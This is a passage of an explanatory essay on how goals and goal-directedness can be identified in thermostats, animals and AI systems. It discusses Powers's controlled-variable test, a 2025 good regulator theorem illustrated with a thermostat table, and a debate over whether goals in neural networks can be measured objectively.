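This distinction separates systems that can negotiate their goals from systems that can't. It puts the fox with the thermostat, since nobody can ask either what it is trying to do. The autopilot accepts a heading from the pilot but can't discuss whether to fly there. Pask did not deny that such taciturn systems have goals. A language model can accept and describe goals in words, so it would fall on the same side as a person, but that doesn't settle where its goals come from.

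### The test for a controlled variable

Each of these proposals is easier to apply if an observer can identify a system's goals. Powers devised a four-step test for this.

1. Guess which variable the system is controlling.
2. Calculate how much a disturbance would change that variable if nothing opposed it.
3. Apply the disturbance. If the variable changes by about the calculated amount, reject the guess.
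4. If it changes much less, find what is opposing the disturbance and check that the system can sense the variable. Blocking the sensor should end the resistance.

The furnace loop described earlier passes the test because colder weather barely changes the room's temperature. Covering its sensor with a warm cloth should make it fail, because the loop would no longer detect the cold.

The test can distinguish a goal from a side effect. Yin imagines a man carrying a sofa from a truck to his living room, which tires him out. If he wanted to be tired, he would refuse help. If he wanted the sofa in the living room, he would accept help, but object if someone carried the sofa back to the truck.

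Yin also used the test on six hungry rats that pressed a lever for food. Each pellet required an average of 5 presses, then 10, then 20. The rats pressed faster as the requirement rose, and the number of pellets they got per minute stayed roughly constant. Yin concludes that the rats were controlling the rate of reward. But every pellet weighed 45 milligrams, so they might instead have been controlling the weight of food they got per minute. If the pellets were twice as heavy, rats that control weight should press half as often, while rats that control the number of pellets should press as before.

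The test can also show which targets are higher in a hierarchy. If a gust tilts the aeroplane's wings while it is on course, the autopilot levels them, so level wings seem to be its goal. But if a gust turns the aeroplane 10 degrees off course, the autopilot tilts the wings by 15 degrees to recover its heading, which shows that the heading is the higher target. The experimenter has to keep the disturbances moderate. Yin points out that a pigeon in a hurricane may move much like a rock of the same weight, and that this does not show that pigeons control nothing.

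*Top-Down Causation by Information Control* proposes another kind of evidence for control from a higher level, which is that several lower-level processes can produce the same outcome. Its example is an RNA-processing enzyme that is built differently in two species of bacteria. Each version could replace the other in a living cell under standard conditions, and the paper treats this as a sign that the cell controls the outcome. The researchers who did the experiment suggested that the two versions share the features that matter. The swap is weak evidence of control, because a rubber plug and a metal plug will both keep a bath full without anything controlling the water level. It would be stronger evidence if a cell switched to a second process by itself when something blocked the first.

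Powers's test objectively identifies what a system controls, but it does not separate agents from regulators, since the thermostat, the autopilot and the fox all pass it. Yin adds that an organism's targets are its own, whereas a thermostat's target belongs to its user, a difference that disturbing the room's temperature could not reveal.

### A theorem about what an observer can attribute

The 1943 definition covered behaviour that "may be interpreted" as directed at a goal. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove a result about when such an interpretation is possible. They assume that time passes in steps and that the present state of a system and its surroundings completely determines the next one. An observer decides where the system ends and its surroundings begin, and chooses a "good set" of combined states. The system is a good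 regulator if some of these good states form a regulating set, which is a group of states that the system and its surroundings never leave once they are in it.

Suppose a thermostat turns its furnace on at 19 degrees or below, turns it off at 21 or above, and otherwise leaves it as it is. At each step the room warms by one degree if the furnace is on and cools by one degree if it is off. The observer counts any temperature from 18 to 22 as good.

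| Furnace now | Room now | Room next | Furnace next |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | 19 | 20 | On |
| On | 20 | 21 | Off |
| Off | 21 | 20 | Off |
| Off | 20 | 19 | On |

These four combinations form a regulating set because each leads to another in the table. The furnace is on only when the room is at 19 or 20, so when it is on, the observer can interpret the thermostat as believing that the room is at one of those temperatures. When the furnace is off, the observer can interpret the thermostat as believing that the room is at 20 or 21.

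These beliefs also change as they should. If the room is at 19 or 20 and the furnace is on, the room will next be at 20 or 21. If the sensor reads 21, the furnace goes off and the belief becomes "20 or 21", which includes the actual temperature. The new belief is vaguer than the evidence, but the theorem allows for forgetting. Because every believed temperature lies between 18 and 22, the observer can say that the thermostat always believes its goal is being met.

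Virgo and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a system is a good regulator if and only if an observer can attribute to it beliefs about its surroundings that update consistently and imply that its goal is being met. This holds even if the system regulates its own internal state, as a fox regulates its body temperature.

However, the beliefs depend on the observer's choices. The regulating set in the example would still work if it included a room at 18 with the furnace on and a room at 22 with the furnace off. An observer who chose this larger set would attribute the belief "18, 19 or 20" to the same thermostat when its furnace is on.

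The beliefs may also be trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so it can have only one belief, roughly that everything is as it should be, and that belief never changes. A detective's beliefs change with each clue. The thermostat, with two beliefs, is close to the doorstop, and a fox tracking a mouse is closer to the detective. The theorem does not measure this difference, but Virgo and colleagues connect the difference with how closely a system's internal state and its surroundings influence each other.

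The theorem takes its name from a 1970 theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, who claimed that anything that regulates a system well must *be* a model of it, meaning roughly that the regulator behaves like a simplified copy of the system. A goalkeeping machine that dives left for shots to the left and right for shots to the right is a model of the shots in this sense. Virgo and colleagues point out that the 1970 proof covers only regulators that are not "unnecessarily complex". If two different dives would both stop a shot to the left and the machine alternates between them, it still saves every shot, but the shot no longer determines which dive it makes.

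The 2025 theorem also covers the alternating machine, but has the weaker conclusion that an observer can interpret the machine as *having* a model. Conant and Ashby also concluded that engineers should always begin by building a model of what they want to regulate. Virgo and colleagues reject this advice because a doorstop works without a model.

The theorem's definition of a good regulator is much looser than Powers's. Suppose a stone lies in a cave where the temperature always stays between 10 and 12 degrees. If the observer counts those temperatures as good, the stone is a good regulator, because the stone and cave together never leave the good set. The stone would fail Powers's test, since it does nothing if someone lights a fire in the cave. The observer chooses the good set, but whether a system resists being pushed out of it is a matter of fact. The theorem therefore does not show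 that every system an observer can describe as having beliefs is controlling something.

### Can anyone measure a goal?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, deny that goal-directedness can be measured objectively. Their subject is AI systems, whose developers would like to detect unwanted goals, but most of their examples concern a mouse in a maze. They criticize MacDermott and colleagues' 2024 measure, which scores the mouse by how well an observer could predict its moves by assuming it is trying to reach some cheese. A mouse that moves at random gets the lowest score, and one that always takes the best route gets the highest.

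One objection is that if the maze contains no cheese, every route is equally good, so a mouse looking for cheese can't be distinguished from one that is wandering. Another is that the goal can be described in too many ways. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. A third is that if two mice compete, the best move for each depends on what the other will do, and the calculation soon becomes impractical.

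Looking inside the system may not help. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, then trained another program to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. They infer that goals are not directly encoded in the weights. They also cite a study which found that cells in mouse brains track progress through a task instead of representing a particular goal.

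A defender of measurement has good answers to most of this. An experimenter can put cheese in the maze, and can offer the mouse white cheese and yellow soap to find out whether it wants cheese or merely something yellow. There may be a best move for two mice even if it is hard to calculate, just as a chess position can have a best move that nobody has found. Someone could run each network on examples from both tasks and see which task's examples it sorts better. If that worked, the weights would contain the information in a form that the program failed to find. The evidence about mouse brains counts against a stored target, but *E. coli* returns to its usual activity without one.

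This reply's strongest point is that a quantity can depend on an observer's choice and still be measurable. A train's speed depends on whether the observer measures it from the platform or from another train, but it has only one right value once the observer has chosen. In the same way, whether the mouse works to get cheese, and how hard, has a definite answer once someone has specified what counts as cheese. Virgo and colleagues similarly hold that the interpretation belongs to the observer but that the patterns in the system that make it possible are real.

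Rajcic and Søgaard accept that these measures may be useful in practice, and ask researchers to state their assumptions and use the measures only where they fit. They still make a convincing case that an observer cannot list all of a system's goals from its behaviour without first deciding what to look for. But they do not show that the answer to a specific question about a goal is only a matter of opinion.

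### Which disagreements are about words

Babcock and McShea credit a falling rock with a minimal goal. *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms* rules out such cases because a goal state requires a continuing supply of energy, unlike a natural equilibrium such as a ball resting at the bottom of a pit. Both sides expect the rock to stay where it lands, so they disagree only about how to use the word "goal". Several other disagreements in this area lead to different predictions.

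| Question | If the answer is yes | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Does a falling rock have a goal? | It stays where it lands | The same |
| Does a thermostat have beliefs? | It heats the room when the sensor reads 19 | The same |
| Is the autopilot's heading its own goal? | It flies east until someone resets it | The same |
| Does a dung beetle carry its own map? | It leaves the pile with the sky hidden | It gets lost |
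| Does a fox compare routes before it moves? | It can walk round a fence on its first attempt | It presses against the wire |
| Can a fox revise its goals? | It stops visiting the henhouse after meeting the dog | It keeps going back |

A dispute can also be partly about words. Babcock and McShea's claim that the aimless bacterium has more agency can be partly tested, although it sounds purely verbal because everyone expects the bacterium to wander and starve. To measure control as they define it, an experimenter could film many bacteria and calculate how much of the variation in their direction depends on the food around them and how much on differences inside the cells. Someone who thinks agency requires self-maintenance could accept the results and still refuse to call the wandering cell more of an agent.
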